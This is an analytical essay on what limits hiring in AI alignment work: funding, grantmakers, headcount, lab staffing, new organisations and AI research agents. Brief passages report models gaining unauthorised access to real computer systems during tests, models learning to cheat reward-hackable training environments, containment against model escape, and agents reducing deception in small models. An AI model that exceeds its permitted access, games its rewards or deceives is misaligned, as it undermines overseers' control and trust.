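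Nobody seems to have published data on how long alignment posts stay open or how many suitable applicants each one gets. Zurek's postings come closest, but they record which skills employers wanted, not whether anyone got the job. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* found nearly the same small share of beginner posts on Anthropic's public board as at eight AI safety organisations. The small share at Anthropic could mean that the lab lacks time for beginners, or that beginner posts fill before anyone counts them.

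With records of vacancies, it would be possible to tell the explanations apart:

| What limits hiring | Junior research posts | Senior research posts | Good runners-up for junior posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few acceptable juniors | Many, open for months | Could go either way | Few |
| Too few supervisors | Few, filled within weeks | Many, open for months | Many |
| Too little money, or no permission to hire | Few, filled within weeks | Few, filled fairly quickly | Many |

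Counting good runners-up would test whether there is a surplus of good candidates, and tracking how long senior posts stay open would help show whether employers lack supervisors or money. Neither measure would be expensive to collect. After each junior hire, an employer could record how many rejected finalists it would have hired with funding for another salary, and how many with both that funding and another supervisor. If the first number is usually zero and the second is not, a shortage of supervisors is limiting hiring.

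Fellowships could do something similar by recording why each place stayed empty. MATS could follow the roughly 63 people on its 2026 waiting list. If, in two years, those who found a supervisor elsewhere are doing about as well as the fellows, the program turned away people the field could have used. A funder could also pay for research managers at randomly chosen teams that want one. If those teams then hired more juniors than the other teams that wanted one, and their work didn't get worse, that would be far better evidence than more interviews.

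## Whether money limits hiring

Some would-be MATS mentors had no job to offer a junior, possibly because of a shortage of money. People use that phrase for several problems. Donors may have too little to give, or they may have plenty but employ too few people to decide where it goes. An employer may also have a grant but not hire, because it doubts that another will follow.

Suppose that donors have $100 million this year for new alignment posts, and that five grantmakers can each assess and approve $12 million of grants. Only $60 million then reaches employers. A researcher costs $300,000 a year, and employers won't fill a post until they hold two years' pay for it. In millions of dollars, the year's grants pay for

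posts = min(100, 5 × 12) / (0.3 × 2) = 100

Another $50 million from donors would add no posts, while a sixth grantmaker would add 20. If employers trusted the funders enough to hire with one year's pay in hand, the same $60 million would support 200 posts, but the funders would have to pay for all 200 again a year later.

### Coefficient Giving's growth in 2025

The best-documented case is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Mendel (2025), who works on Coefficient's technical safety team, reports in *three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that the team tripled its headcount in a year. Its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025, and the team thought each dollar did about as much good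 as before. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives slightly higher figures of $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025, with the 2025 money spread over more than 200 grants.

A funder that picks its best projects first should get lower returns per dollar as it gives more. If the average return stayed the same, the extra $111 million did as much good per dollar as the first $46 million. The simplest explanation is that good projects existed but nobody had time to find or assess them. One of Mendel's colleagues commented that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, areas the colleague knew less well.

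Grantmakers also help create projects. Mendel describes a researcher, Jason Gross, who asked for $10,000 to run an experiment. After several conversations about more ambitious plans, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million, and they founded Theorem, a company that works on proving software correct. Both told Mendel they would probably have been less ambitious without the grant. This is one success story, chosen for a recruiting post, but it is a clear case of a grantmaker's time leading to a new employer.

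The claim about impact per dollar is weaker because the team was judging its own grants, most of them less than a year old. Staffing also wasn't the only thing that changed. According to Coefficient Giving, better AI models had made safety experiments easier, and the team published a detailed call for proposals and simplified its approvals. By early 2025, the team had concluded that technical safety lacked funding and talent rather than promising research directions. A funder that has decided to triple its giving will usually hire people to do it, so staff and grants would rise together even if a lack of staff had never limited its grantmaking.

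The figures also don't show how many research posts the money created. McAleese's growth rate of 21% implies that technical AI safety added about 105 FTEs in the year to 2025. If the extra $111 million had paid for all of them and nothing else, each would have cost over $1 million. So much of the money must have gone to other things, such as computing, academics who already had jobs, salaries for later years, or people McAleese didn't count.

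### Larger grants in 2026

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives figures for a wider category that includes security and field-building. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to pass $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. In March, its chief executive warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because grantmakers might spend their time setting up new organisations instead.

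Hiring explains only part of this growth. Coefficient shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved a $10 million grant, for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Its grants have also become much bigger. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. One of $160 million, to a new alignment organisation called Resolution, exceeds the technical safety team's total giving in 2025.

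The number of grantmakers therefore doesn't set a fixed limit on how much money they can give away. A quick estimate from March 2026, which its author described as low-confidence, put the world's AI safety grantmakers at 30 to 60 FTEs. This seems plausible, since Bergal's figures imply about 33 at Coefficient alone. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* tells applicants that a new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At $30 million each, 30 to 60 people could move $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion a year, and at $100 million each, $3 billion to $6 billion.

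Moving money faster may lead to worse grant decisions. In a reply to *What's the case for hiring more grantmakers*, Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, says that AI safety funders now seem to require less rigorous investigations than they did a year earlier, though he stresses that this is only his impression. If the old investigations were more thorough than necessary, funders caused some of the shortage of grantmakers themselves. If they weren't, funders have eased a shortage of grants by making more bad ones, which will take a few years to show.

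Coefficient still says staff time is the main limit on its impact. The writer Scott Alexander questioned this in the comments on the recruiting post. He named five organisations, including Apollo, METR and MATS, that he thought could usefully absorb an extra $10 million, and asked why anyone needed more grantmakers to give it to them. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some groups want money from other donors, that others could use more money but not well enough to meet Coefficient's standard, and that the rest are waiting for someone to look at their budgets again. Only the last reason clearly shows a shortage of staff time for evaluation. Groups that want other donors lack money from those donors, and funding groups below the standard may be a worse use of money.

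Funders also have trouble hiring, for reasons similar to those of employers. Mendel says his team wants people who could succeed in research, and most of them would rather do research. When Coefficient offered him the job, it had no other candidates left. The grantmaker who answered Alexander added that the organisation can hire only so many early-career people before it needs more experienced managers. A senior researcher who becomes a grantmaker may fund dozens of junior posts but can no longer supervise the people who fill them.

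Some of the new grants are large enough to test whether employers can absorb the money. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which had 10 FTEs in McAleese's count. At an illustrative $500,000 a person, $35 million a year would pay for 70 people. In the supervision model, a group of ten that grew by 22% a year would have about 15 after two years. If Redwood has 50 good researchers by then, that would be strong evidence against the premise that extra money does not soon create posts, whereas 15 researchers and a very large computing bill would make the premise much more plausible.

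Coefficient Giving wants its strongest grantees to consider larger computing budgets and higher salaries to compete for talent. Both may improve the research, but neither necessarily leads to more hiring. Suppose nonprofits employ 100 senior researchers at $300,000 each, and a donor gives them another $10 million for senior salaries. If nobody else can do the work, the nonprofits can pay the same 100 people $400,000 each. Higher pay adds researchers only when it attracts people from other work or keeps people who would otherwise have left.

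### One funder behind many employers

According to an estimate from early 2025, Good Ventures, through Coefficient, provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and many organisations got about 80% of their budgets from it. The figures in *AI safety funder bulletin* imply an even higher share for 2025, but they are often guesses, and some money may be counted twice because funders give to each other.

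| Funder | Given in 2025 | Share | Expected in 2026 | Share | Staff (FTE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | 72% | $1,000 million | 56% | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $350 million | 20% | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 million | 14% | 2 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 6% | 8 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $30 million | 2% | 8 |
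| Six smaller funders | $29 million | 5% | about $50 million | 3% | 8 |

The concentration index for these funders is about 5,400 in 2025 and 3,800 in 2026, compared with 324 for technical employers. Employers that look independent may therefore have to stop hiring for the same reason.

Suppose 20 nonprofits each get 80% of their income from the same funder, which cuts its giving to each by a quarter. All 20 lose a fifth of their budgets at once, and someone laid off by one will find that the other 19 have lost money too. If each nonprofit had its own main funder, and one funder in ten made such a cut in a typical year, two nonprofits would lose a fifth of their budgets and the other 18 could hire the people those two laid off. As with hiring freezes in cybersecurity, having many independent funders would keep the losses from all happening at once, though it wouldn't reduce the average loss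 over the years.

By one account from January 2025, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on digital minds, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Even if each decision was sensible, an employer in one of those groups lost its largest likely donor however good its work was, and so did every similar employer that its staff might have moved to.

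A change in how the funder uses its staff can have a similar effect. Coefficient closed an open call for AI governance proposals in 2026 because it wanted its grantmakers to spend more time finding founders for projects it had chosen. Anyone who had planned to apply through that call had to find another route to funding.

The funder's expertise also influences which specialisms grow. A commenter on Mendel's post argued that Coefficient seldom funds work on what they consider the hard parts of alignment, mainly because few of its grantmakers have the technical background to judge it. If that is right, researchers in those areas could be short of money while interpretability and control have more than they can spend.

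Some employers are much less exposed, because labs pay their safety staff out of their own budgets and governments pay for institutes such as UK AISI. In McAleese's count, the three best-known labs and UK AISI have 22% of technical FTEs. One large funder can also be steadier than a dozen small ones, and Coefficient has supported AI safety since 2015. Even so, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* called total funding "still too low" and said Coefficient could usually point outside donors to projects two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. The multiple is that high partly because Good Ventures is badly placed to support some of those projects.

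### Money from AI companies' shares

Anthropic is probably the largest new source of money. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion when it went public on November 19. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. One per cent of the founders' pledge would roughly equal what Coefficient expected to commit to AI safety in 2026.

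Nobody can hire on the basis of these pledges yet. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, points out that the founders could change their minds and that the gifts' value depends on the share price. In March, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* put the same pledges at $37.8 billion. Their value nearly tripled in eight months without anyone promising a larger share, and it could fall just as fast.

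Much of the stock is also locked up. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), most existing holders must wait up to 180 days to sell and the co-founders up to 365, though other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day. KSL reports that many employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027. At least one co-founder plans to donate sooner.

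It is unclear how much of the new money will reach alignment research. Anthropic's founders have not divided their pledges by cause, and charities that work on global health and animal welfare hope for a share. David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, although he expects the founders to follow through eventually. New donors will also need advice from the same small group of grantmakers, and 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might therefore take years to spend. Coefficient is the main funder of both 80,000 Hours and Transformer, so few published accounts of the funding shortage are fully independent of Coefficient.

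The table's $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is an estimate based on its $130 million of grants by mid-2026 and its plan to give $1 billion across all causes that year. The foundation's program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people as well as the safety of models, so only part of the money will pay for alignment researchers. The bulletin's totals are too low, perhaps especially for universities, because it leaves out government grants.

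Some employers won't take the new money. METR, one of three evaluations employers in McAleese's table, told Transformer that it refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. It does this to keep its judgements of the companies impartial. Evaluators may therefore stay short of money while organisations that do similar work under looser rules have plenty. Donors with no ties to the industry become more valuable to METR as other organisations' funding grows.

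### Whether to give before the money arrives

Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, argued in December 2025 that donors who expected a wave of Anthropic money should give sooner. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. The donor could give it all now, or half now and half next year. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9%, from $1.1 million to $1.2 million, but next year's by only 1%. If each percentage increase in the budget does the same amount of good, a dollar does about nine times as much good this year as next.

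Early donations can also help a charity prepare to use later ones. Kaufman found in running his own project that growth takes time, and he thought gifts that helped organisations get ready were especially valuable. For alignment employers, early giving is much better at easing a shortage of management than a shortage of experienced researchers. A nonprofit that hires a head of operations or a research manager in 2026 could be ready to expand by the time Anthropic's employees can sell their shares. But juniors hired that year would not become seniors until 2030, given the four years assumed in the supervision model.

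Kaufman was partly right. AI safety money became much more plentiful in 2026, but the big increase at Coefficient Giving came mainly from its existing donor, Good Ventures, before the public offering. Coefficient now uses similar reasoning. It told grantees that money received today is worth more than money received in two years, because organisations need time to plan and hire. In global health, it raised its 2026 commitment to projects recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell from $175 million to $1 billion, partly so that those projects could absorb more money later.

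Donors have less reason to give early to groups that can't expect much new money, because those groups will be about as short of money next year as they are now. Money will continue to limit what they can do. As a private foundation, Good Ventures can't pay for election campaigns and can do little to support lobbying. Transformer thought PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, and MIRI were unlikely to receive much from Anthropic's staff. Political work that Anthropic favours is better funded. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. This is weak evidence about alignment hiring, because advocacy groups employ few alignment researchers.

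Small research groups matter more to this question. If a grantmaker can assess 25 proposals a year, whatever their size, it could give out $500 million in grants of $20 million but only $2.5 million in grants of $100,000. A funder that is short of staff will therefore prefer large grants. The Long-Term Future Fund, which specialises in grants of $5,000 to $200,000, has the equivalent of one full-time employee and gives about $3 million a year. *AI safety funder bulletin* warns that the fund's payments may be late while it reorganises.

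Yet small grants can lead to new employers. Hobbhahn, Apollo's founder, began his safety research in 2022 on a grant from that fund. He told Bergal that personal grants freed him from worrying about money and career stability, and that it encouraged him to know someone had bet on him. A field with $1 billion a year could still lose another founder like him if a request for $50,000 went unread because nobody had time.

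### Hiring on money that vanished

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX is the field's main warning against relying on expected donations. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, became a major donor to AI safety through the FTX Future Fund. When the exchange collapsed in 2022 amid fraud, nonprofits lost grants they had been counting on, and the bankruptcy led to clawbacks of money already paid. People had left other jobs to start or join organisations that depended on the fund. Nobody seems to have counted them, though one participant in a later discussion guessed there might have been hundreds. The same person recalled that funding fell back to roughly its earlier level while the field had many more people to pay, so grants were harder to get than before the boom.

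Such a collapse can waste supervision as well as money. Suppose two senior researchers hire four juniors on a promised two-year grant, and the money disappears after six months. The seniors have spent half a year training people who must leave just as they become useful. Unless another employer takes them on, the field has used scarce mentoring and gained no supervisors. In Bergal's 2023 survey, seven of the 329 respondents still named the FTX fund among the four biggest influences on their careers, so some of its effect may last.

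Anthropic's money is safer in one respect because it comes from a company with real products and revenue. Kaufman told Transformer that gifts of legitimately earned shares would not face the same clawbacks even if the AI industry crashed. But a nonprofit that hires now because it expects a donation in 2027 could still be left short if the share price falls or the donor's priorities change. It can protect itself by waiting for the transfer, or by using the first gift to build a reserve before adding staff. Both choices delay hiring, and if the donor is generous, outsiders may mistake this caution for a shortage of supervisors.

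Longer grants reduce this risk. Redwood's grant covers two years, and Coefficient is renewing its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years. These are good terms for a nonprofit, but juniors in the supervision model take four years to become seniors, so an employer that hires one on a two-year grant has to trust that someone will fund the last two years of training.

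## Whether employers could hire more than they do

An employer with enough money to hire may still not do so because it rejects people who could do the job, lacks internal permission to add posts, or prefers to use its staff for something else. If decisions like these explain why there are so few alignment jobs, employers could create more without waiting years for juniors to become seniors. Employers mostly answer that their caution protects the few people able to supervise.

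### Hiring standards and personal networks

A set of interviews included seven leaders and recruiters and 18 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, policy, law and operations. Thirteen of the professionals said moving into AI safety was the most complicated career change they had ever made. One applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages in eight months, including two work tests, several interviews and a work trial.

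Employers' own accounts suggest that some could have hired sooner. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post. A hiring manager elsewhere routinely found at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. Yet posts stayed empty for months, and some applicants reported that employers openly preferred an empty post to the risk of a wrong hire. Five people involved in hiring said that questions meant to test a candidate's values mostly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events the candidate had attended and which terms they used. Someone who had spent 20 years running hospital programs could easily fail such a test despite caring just as much about AI risk.

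Employers reply that a good CV can mislead. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. A commenter who defended employers pointed out that some had hired experienced outsiders and regretted it, for reasons that were hard to spot in advance.

Most of the applicants came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so people with frustrating stories are probably overrepresented. Many also came from operations, policy or communications, and hiring for research posts may work differently.

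Employers and applicants also disagree about how much help an experienced outsider needs. Several participants in *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety for most generalist jobs within weeks. A reader doubted this was possible without a great deal of individual mentoring. If the reader is right, even people with 15 years' experience use up scarce supervision at first.

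A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows when caution pays. Suppose that a good hire gives a team work worth 12 months of a senior researcher's time, after subtracting the supervision. A bad hire contributes nothing and wastes six months of senior time. If a candidate has a chance q of working out, the average gain in months from hiring them is

12q − 6(1 − q) = 18q − 6

The expected gain is positive whenever q, the chance that the hire succeeds, is above one third. If the alternative is an empty post, the team should hire someone with an even chance of success, for an average gain of three months. But suppose a bad hire loses the team 18 months, because a project fails and a neglected junior quits. The expected gain is then 30q − 18, so a candidate needs a better than 60% chance of success. Hiring the same person now loses three months on average. Two reasonable managers could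 therefore agree on a candidate's chance of success but disagree about hiring them, because they have different estimates of the damage a bad hire does.

A team can also wait for someone better. With the first set of numbers, a candidate with a 60% chance is worth 4.8 months and one with an 80% chance is worth 8.4. If the team loses half a month of senior time for each month the post is empty, waiting is worthwhile only if the better candidate turns up within about seven months. Managers may overlook this loss because the work a new colleague would have done is less visible than a bad hire.

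References matter because they change what the employer knows. Suppose a trusted colleague recommends an insider, who has a 70% chance of working out. Outsiders have a 60% chance on average, but half of them have a 90% chance and the other half only 30%. Without a trial, the employer should pick the insider, for an expected gain of 6.6 months of senior time. If a trial reveals which kind of outsider a candidate is, the employer can hire the stronger kind, for an expected gain of 10.2 months, and otherwise hire the insider. This raises the average gain to 8.4 months, so the trial is worth up to 1.8 months. An employer that can run the trial with two weeks of senior time should run it. One that needs two months should hire the insider, even though it knows it will miss some good outsiders.

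### Whether higher pay would solve the problem

The post *Have You Tried Hiring People?* collects a 2022 argument about the alignment nonprofit MIRI, which reportedly had plenty of money but too few researchers. Critics asked why it didn't raise salaries until enough qualified people applied. MIRI expected applicants for research fellowships to have attended one of its workshops, but the most recent workshop one critic could find was in 2018. He suggested that MIRI use a headhunter, which might cost $50,000 to $100,000 per hire.

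Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI risk but knew about MIRI's hiring only secondhand, replied that money buys results mainly when they are easy to measure. Judging alignment research requires reading it, checking its facts and hearing the argument for why it matters, which takes time from the same researchers who are already too busy. Another participant, Daniel Kirmani, proposed checking a random sample of the work and paying people according to its quality. That would reduce the time spent checking, but beginners also need guidance before they finish a project, because paying for quality gives them a reason to choose a good question but doesn't help them recognise one.

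An account by a former MIRI employee who had helped with recruitment partly supports both sides. MIRI lacked strong managers, so it looked for people who could direct themselves. It also lacked great recruiters, and the former employee guessed that it paid engineers about 60% of what they could have earned at a company like Facebook. The main recruiter was also good at research. The former employee roughly estimated that this person spent about a year on hiring, and that the people hired did about a year of work in return. A full-time professional recruiter might have made the same hires without taking up the time of someone who could do research, but only if the recruiter had enough judgement to recognise the right candidates.

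MIRI is only one organisation, and it has since shifted its focus to public advocacy. The critics' suggestion is also less hypothetical now that some safety jobs at labs pay over $400,000. That pay may attract more applicants without making their work any easier to judge.

Kokotajlo also suggested, tentatively, that the best researchers are many times more productive than good ones. If so, employers lose little by rejecting an average candidate but a great deal by rejecting an exceptional one, and the evidence from MATS suggests that written applications are a poor way to tell them apart. If ability varies enormously and employers can't see it in advance, they should try out more people and keep fewer of them, rather than hire only people somebody already knows. Whether they can do this depends again on how much senior time each trial takes.

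### Headcount limits

Large organisations usually control hiring through headcount, the number of posts that senior management lets a team fill. A team can therefore have willing supervisors and money for salaries but no permission to hire. In interviews for MATS, Teichman found this at some larger, well-established organisations that clearly had room to grow. He described them as exceptions to the general shortage of supervisors and did not say how many there were.

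Suppose a team is limited to 30 posts and has 12 senior researchers who can each guide two juniors. It could supervise 24 juniors, but the seniors fill 12 of the posts, which leaves only 18. More applicants or money would not increase the number of juniors, and an extra supervisor would reduce it by taking one of the posts. Management could add six juniors by raising the limit to 36.

A limit on headcount rather than spending also discourages managers from hiring beginners. A manager with $900,000 might choose between three juniors at $300,000 each and two seniors at $450,000 each. If the manager can fill only two posts, the choice is between two juniors and two seniors, which makes the juniors much less attractive. Such a team will ask for experienced people even if it has plenty of time to teach. Some of the demand for seniority that employers report could therefore come from headcount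 limits, which would make supervisors look scarcer than they are.

Headcount limits may also explain why some would-be MATS mentors had no job to offer. An outside program can get around the limit for a few months by paying a fellow's stipend, but the limit applies again when the fellowship ends and the fellow looks for a job.

Companies have good reasons to limit headcount. Every team wants more people, so someone has to compare their claims, and a salaried post is harder to reverse than a one-off purchase. But these reasons don't show that the limit for alignment teams is the right one. A company gets the full revenue from a new product, while most of the benefit of safer AI goes to people outside the company. Managers who compare teams by what they add to the business will therefore tend to give alignment too few posts, even if they apply the same rule to every team.

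### What frontier labs do with their staff

The executives who set headcount at a frontier lab also control a great deal of money. Glass.ai's figures imply that about 3% of employees at four labs worked full-time on safety in early 2026. Raising that to 4% would take about 110 more people. If each cost $1 million a year, including computing, the total would be $110 million a year. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $380 billion in March 2026. A lack of money is therefore a poor explanation for the size of frontier labs' safety teams.

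Anthropic has also shown how quickly a lab can move people when its leaders want to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide effort that began in early April, after the security team decided that the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

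Glass.ai had counted only 119 people in all of Anthropic's safety work, so the transfer nominally more than doubled that number. But most of these engineers weren't doing alignment research. The effort reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outgoing traffic from computing clusters by default, and retired old systems. This makes it harder for someone to steal a model or for a model to escape, but it doesn't explain why a model would try to escape. Anthropic makes the same distinction when discussing tests in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, saying that containment and monitoring catch dangerous actions but don't address their causes.

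The transfer was also temporary. If the average engineer stayed for three months, 150 engineers did about 38 person-years of work, as much as a permanent team of 38 would do every year. Anthropic already employed them, so the transfer created no jobs for outsiders.

Security work is easier to staff through transfers because a manager can check whether it is finished, for example by confirming that an account no longer has access to the weights. No comparable check would show an alignment team that its model has the right goals. Kokotajlo's point about measurement therefore applies to transfers as well as to salaries. A group of 150 capable engineers can follow a security plan, but before they could do the same for alignment, someone would have to work out the plan.

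Some alignment work does suit ordinary engineers, such as checking and repairing the reinforcement learning environments that Anthropic uses to train its models. An environment is a simulated task in which a model earns rewards for doing well. If a model can earn the reward by cheating, training may teach it to cheat more widely, and Anthropic considers such flaws a disproportionate cause of misaligned behaviour. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them, because a person had to judge each one that its automated tools flagged. In April it stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and asked the people responsible for each environment to test and fix it. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

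A lab can therefore usefully employ many more people on alignment than it could employ as alignment researchers. Judgement still matters, since Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed real problems as false alarms.

According to MATS, labs mostly hire internally for the jobs that turn safety research into finished systems. They have good reason to, because the work involves making a model less harmful without making it worse at coding or following instructions, and outsiders can't practise this without access to those systems. In Penrose's terms, internal recruits also save managers' time because they already know the company. But a lab that doubles its safety work this way may offer no more openings than before to newcomers finishing a fellowship.

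Moving senior researchers would affect supervision more directly than moving engineers. If a lab moved ten senior researchers from training new models to alignment research, each working with two juniors, it would gain 30 alignment researchers, 20 of them in posts open to newcomers. A lab that says it lacks alignment supervisors has, to some extent, chosen to use its senior staff on other work.

The labs have two reasonable replies. The first is that people who are excellent at making models more capable may have poor judgement about alignment, or little interest in it. One participant in the debate over AI safety founders noted that Anthropic struggles to find talented people who also share its mission, a quality it especially wants in its safety teams. The second is that moving staff to alignment slows a lab's other work, and a lab that does so alone may fall behind its competitors. Anthropic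 says that a company can put safety ahead of speed in its own decisions, but that preventing an industry-wide race to the bottom takes agreed processes. The second reply explains why labs keep their best people on other work, but it also means that the size of their alignment teams is partly a choice.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* says that many of the company's safety goals need people from many departments, so counting only dedicated safety staff misses some of the effort. But since someone who spends a tenth of their time on safety is unlikely to supervise a beginner, the size of dedicated teams is still a better guide to how many newcomers a lab can train.

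### Founding new organisations

New employers might add posts even if existing ones won't. Zurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites a MATS report that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 founded an AI safety organisation. If ten founders from a group of 100 alumni worked in pairs, and each pair's organisation grew to five people, the median in McAleese's count, they would create 25 posts, including their own. That would be a large exception to the assumption that trainees only fill posts. But MATS is unusually selective, some of these founders would have started an organisation anyway, and the 10% includes organisations that may since have closed. The average fellowship probably leads to far fewer new posts per 100 alumni.

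Kidd argues in *AI safety undervalues founders* that funders have sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. An influential memo in 2022 warned that recruiting a mass movement would dilute the field's quality. He points out that frontier AI companies then grew two- or threefold a year without apparent concern about dilution. He wants more support for incubators such as Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Halcyon Futures, which help founders start organisations. He credits Halcyon with helping to launch the interpretability company Goodfire. Kidd has advised Catalyze Impact for years, so he isn't a neutral judge of incubators.

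On Into AI Safety, he said that founding is hard to plan for because it has no standard path, whereas a researcher can publish an excellent paper and get a reference from someone well known. Large donors often start by funding a first version of the project for three to six months, and founders need references to get even that. Incubators can introduce founders to people who might provide them.

This reliance on references limits how much capacity new organisations can add. Zurek observes that incubators and funders want founders to have credibility, which people mostly earn through a research career. Many of the founders Kidd names, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and Beth Barnes of METR, work in research-heavy roles. A new organisation may therefore take its leader from the small group of people who could supervise juniors elsewhere.

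Suppose a senior researcher who guides two juniors leaves a lab to found a nonprofit. Fundraising and management take up half the founder's time, so the founder can now guide only one. If no one at the lab can make up for the lost supervision, the field can train one fewer junior. But if the lab has spare supervisors but too few posts, it can give the founder's old post to a junior, and the field also gains the nonprofit's junior. Founding a nonprofit therefore helps much more when posts are scarce than when supervision is. The loss of supervision may also be temporary, since a successful founder can hire other seniors. Apollo Research, for example, had 19 FTEs in McAleese's count.

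Each new organisation also needs its own payroll, accounts, fundraising and management. As an illustration, if this work takes one and a half people at an organisation of five, 20 such organisations would use 30 of their 100 staff on it. Two organisations of 50 might need only five people each, leaving 90 for research instead of 70. Senior operations staff are already among the hardest people to hire, and many small employers would have to compete for them. A fiscal sponsor (an established nonprofit that handles money and legal matters for smaller projects) can take over some of this work, but it can't manage the projects' researchers.

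A critic of Kidd's essay worried instead that young people encouraged to found something in "AI safety" will end up selling training environments to frontier labs, which could speed up AI development without making it safer. Kidd knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety community that did this, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. The critic replied that selling these environments had only recently become very profitable and offered to bet that many more start-ups would follow. If the critic is right, a count of new employers will overstate the number of new alignment jobs.

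Companies that sell safety products could fund their growth from sales, which would make them less dependent on a few donors. Transformer's *How profits can drive AI safety* compares these companies with cybersecurity firms, part of a $300 billion industry that grew because businesses need systems people can trust. But customers pay to fix problems they already have, such as a chatbot that leaks private data. They have much less reason to pay for research on whether a future model might deceive its developers, so this growth may add many safety jobs but few in alignment.

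Founders could also come from outside the field. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* argues that fellowships designed for beginners fail mid-career professionals, and proposes a workshop followed by a grant and help finding a co-founder. Of the experienced professionals interviewed about moving into AI safety, five had turned to building their own projects after long efforts to get in by the usual routes, and three more were exploring the idea. Most mid-career professionals from outside the field couldn't supervise alignment research, but someone who has spent 15 years running organisations could provide the management skills a researcher lacks. If such a partner handled fundraising and operations, the founder in the earlier example could keep guiding two juniors instead of one.

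## How AI research agents change the need for staff

AI research agents might free far more of a senior researcher's time than a co-founder who takes over fundraising can. These agents use language models to write code, run experiments and report the results with little human help. If they can do a junior's work, a senior can produce more without supervising anyone. But someone, often the same senior, will have to give the agents good problems and check their results.

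### What agents can do on their own

Agents do best on alignment problems that people already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small language models, including deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one GPU, and send it to a separate evaluator. On each of three to five public tests, the evaluator calculated

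closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

It combined these fractions with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one test scored zero.

For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never seen. Twenty-eight safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own. Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so a full run of five agents cost up to $960, excluding GPU costs. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

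The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their methods, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The researchers had also worked in AI safety for only 2.5 years on average, which would make many of them juniors in the supervision model. The study is therefore decent evidence that agents can do some of a good junior's work, but weak evidence that they can replace a supervisor, because people had already done much of the supervisor's work by choosing the problems and validating the tests.

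Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an earlier experiment with the same division of labour. The task was to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best achievable performance, and agents closed 97%. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

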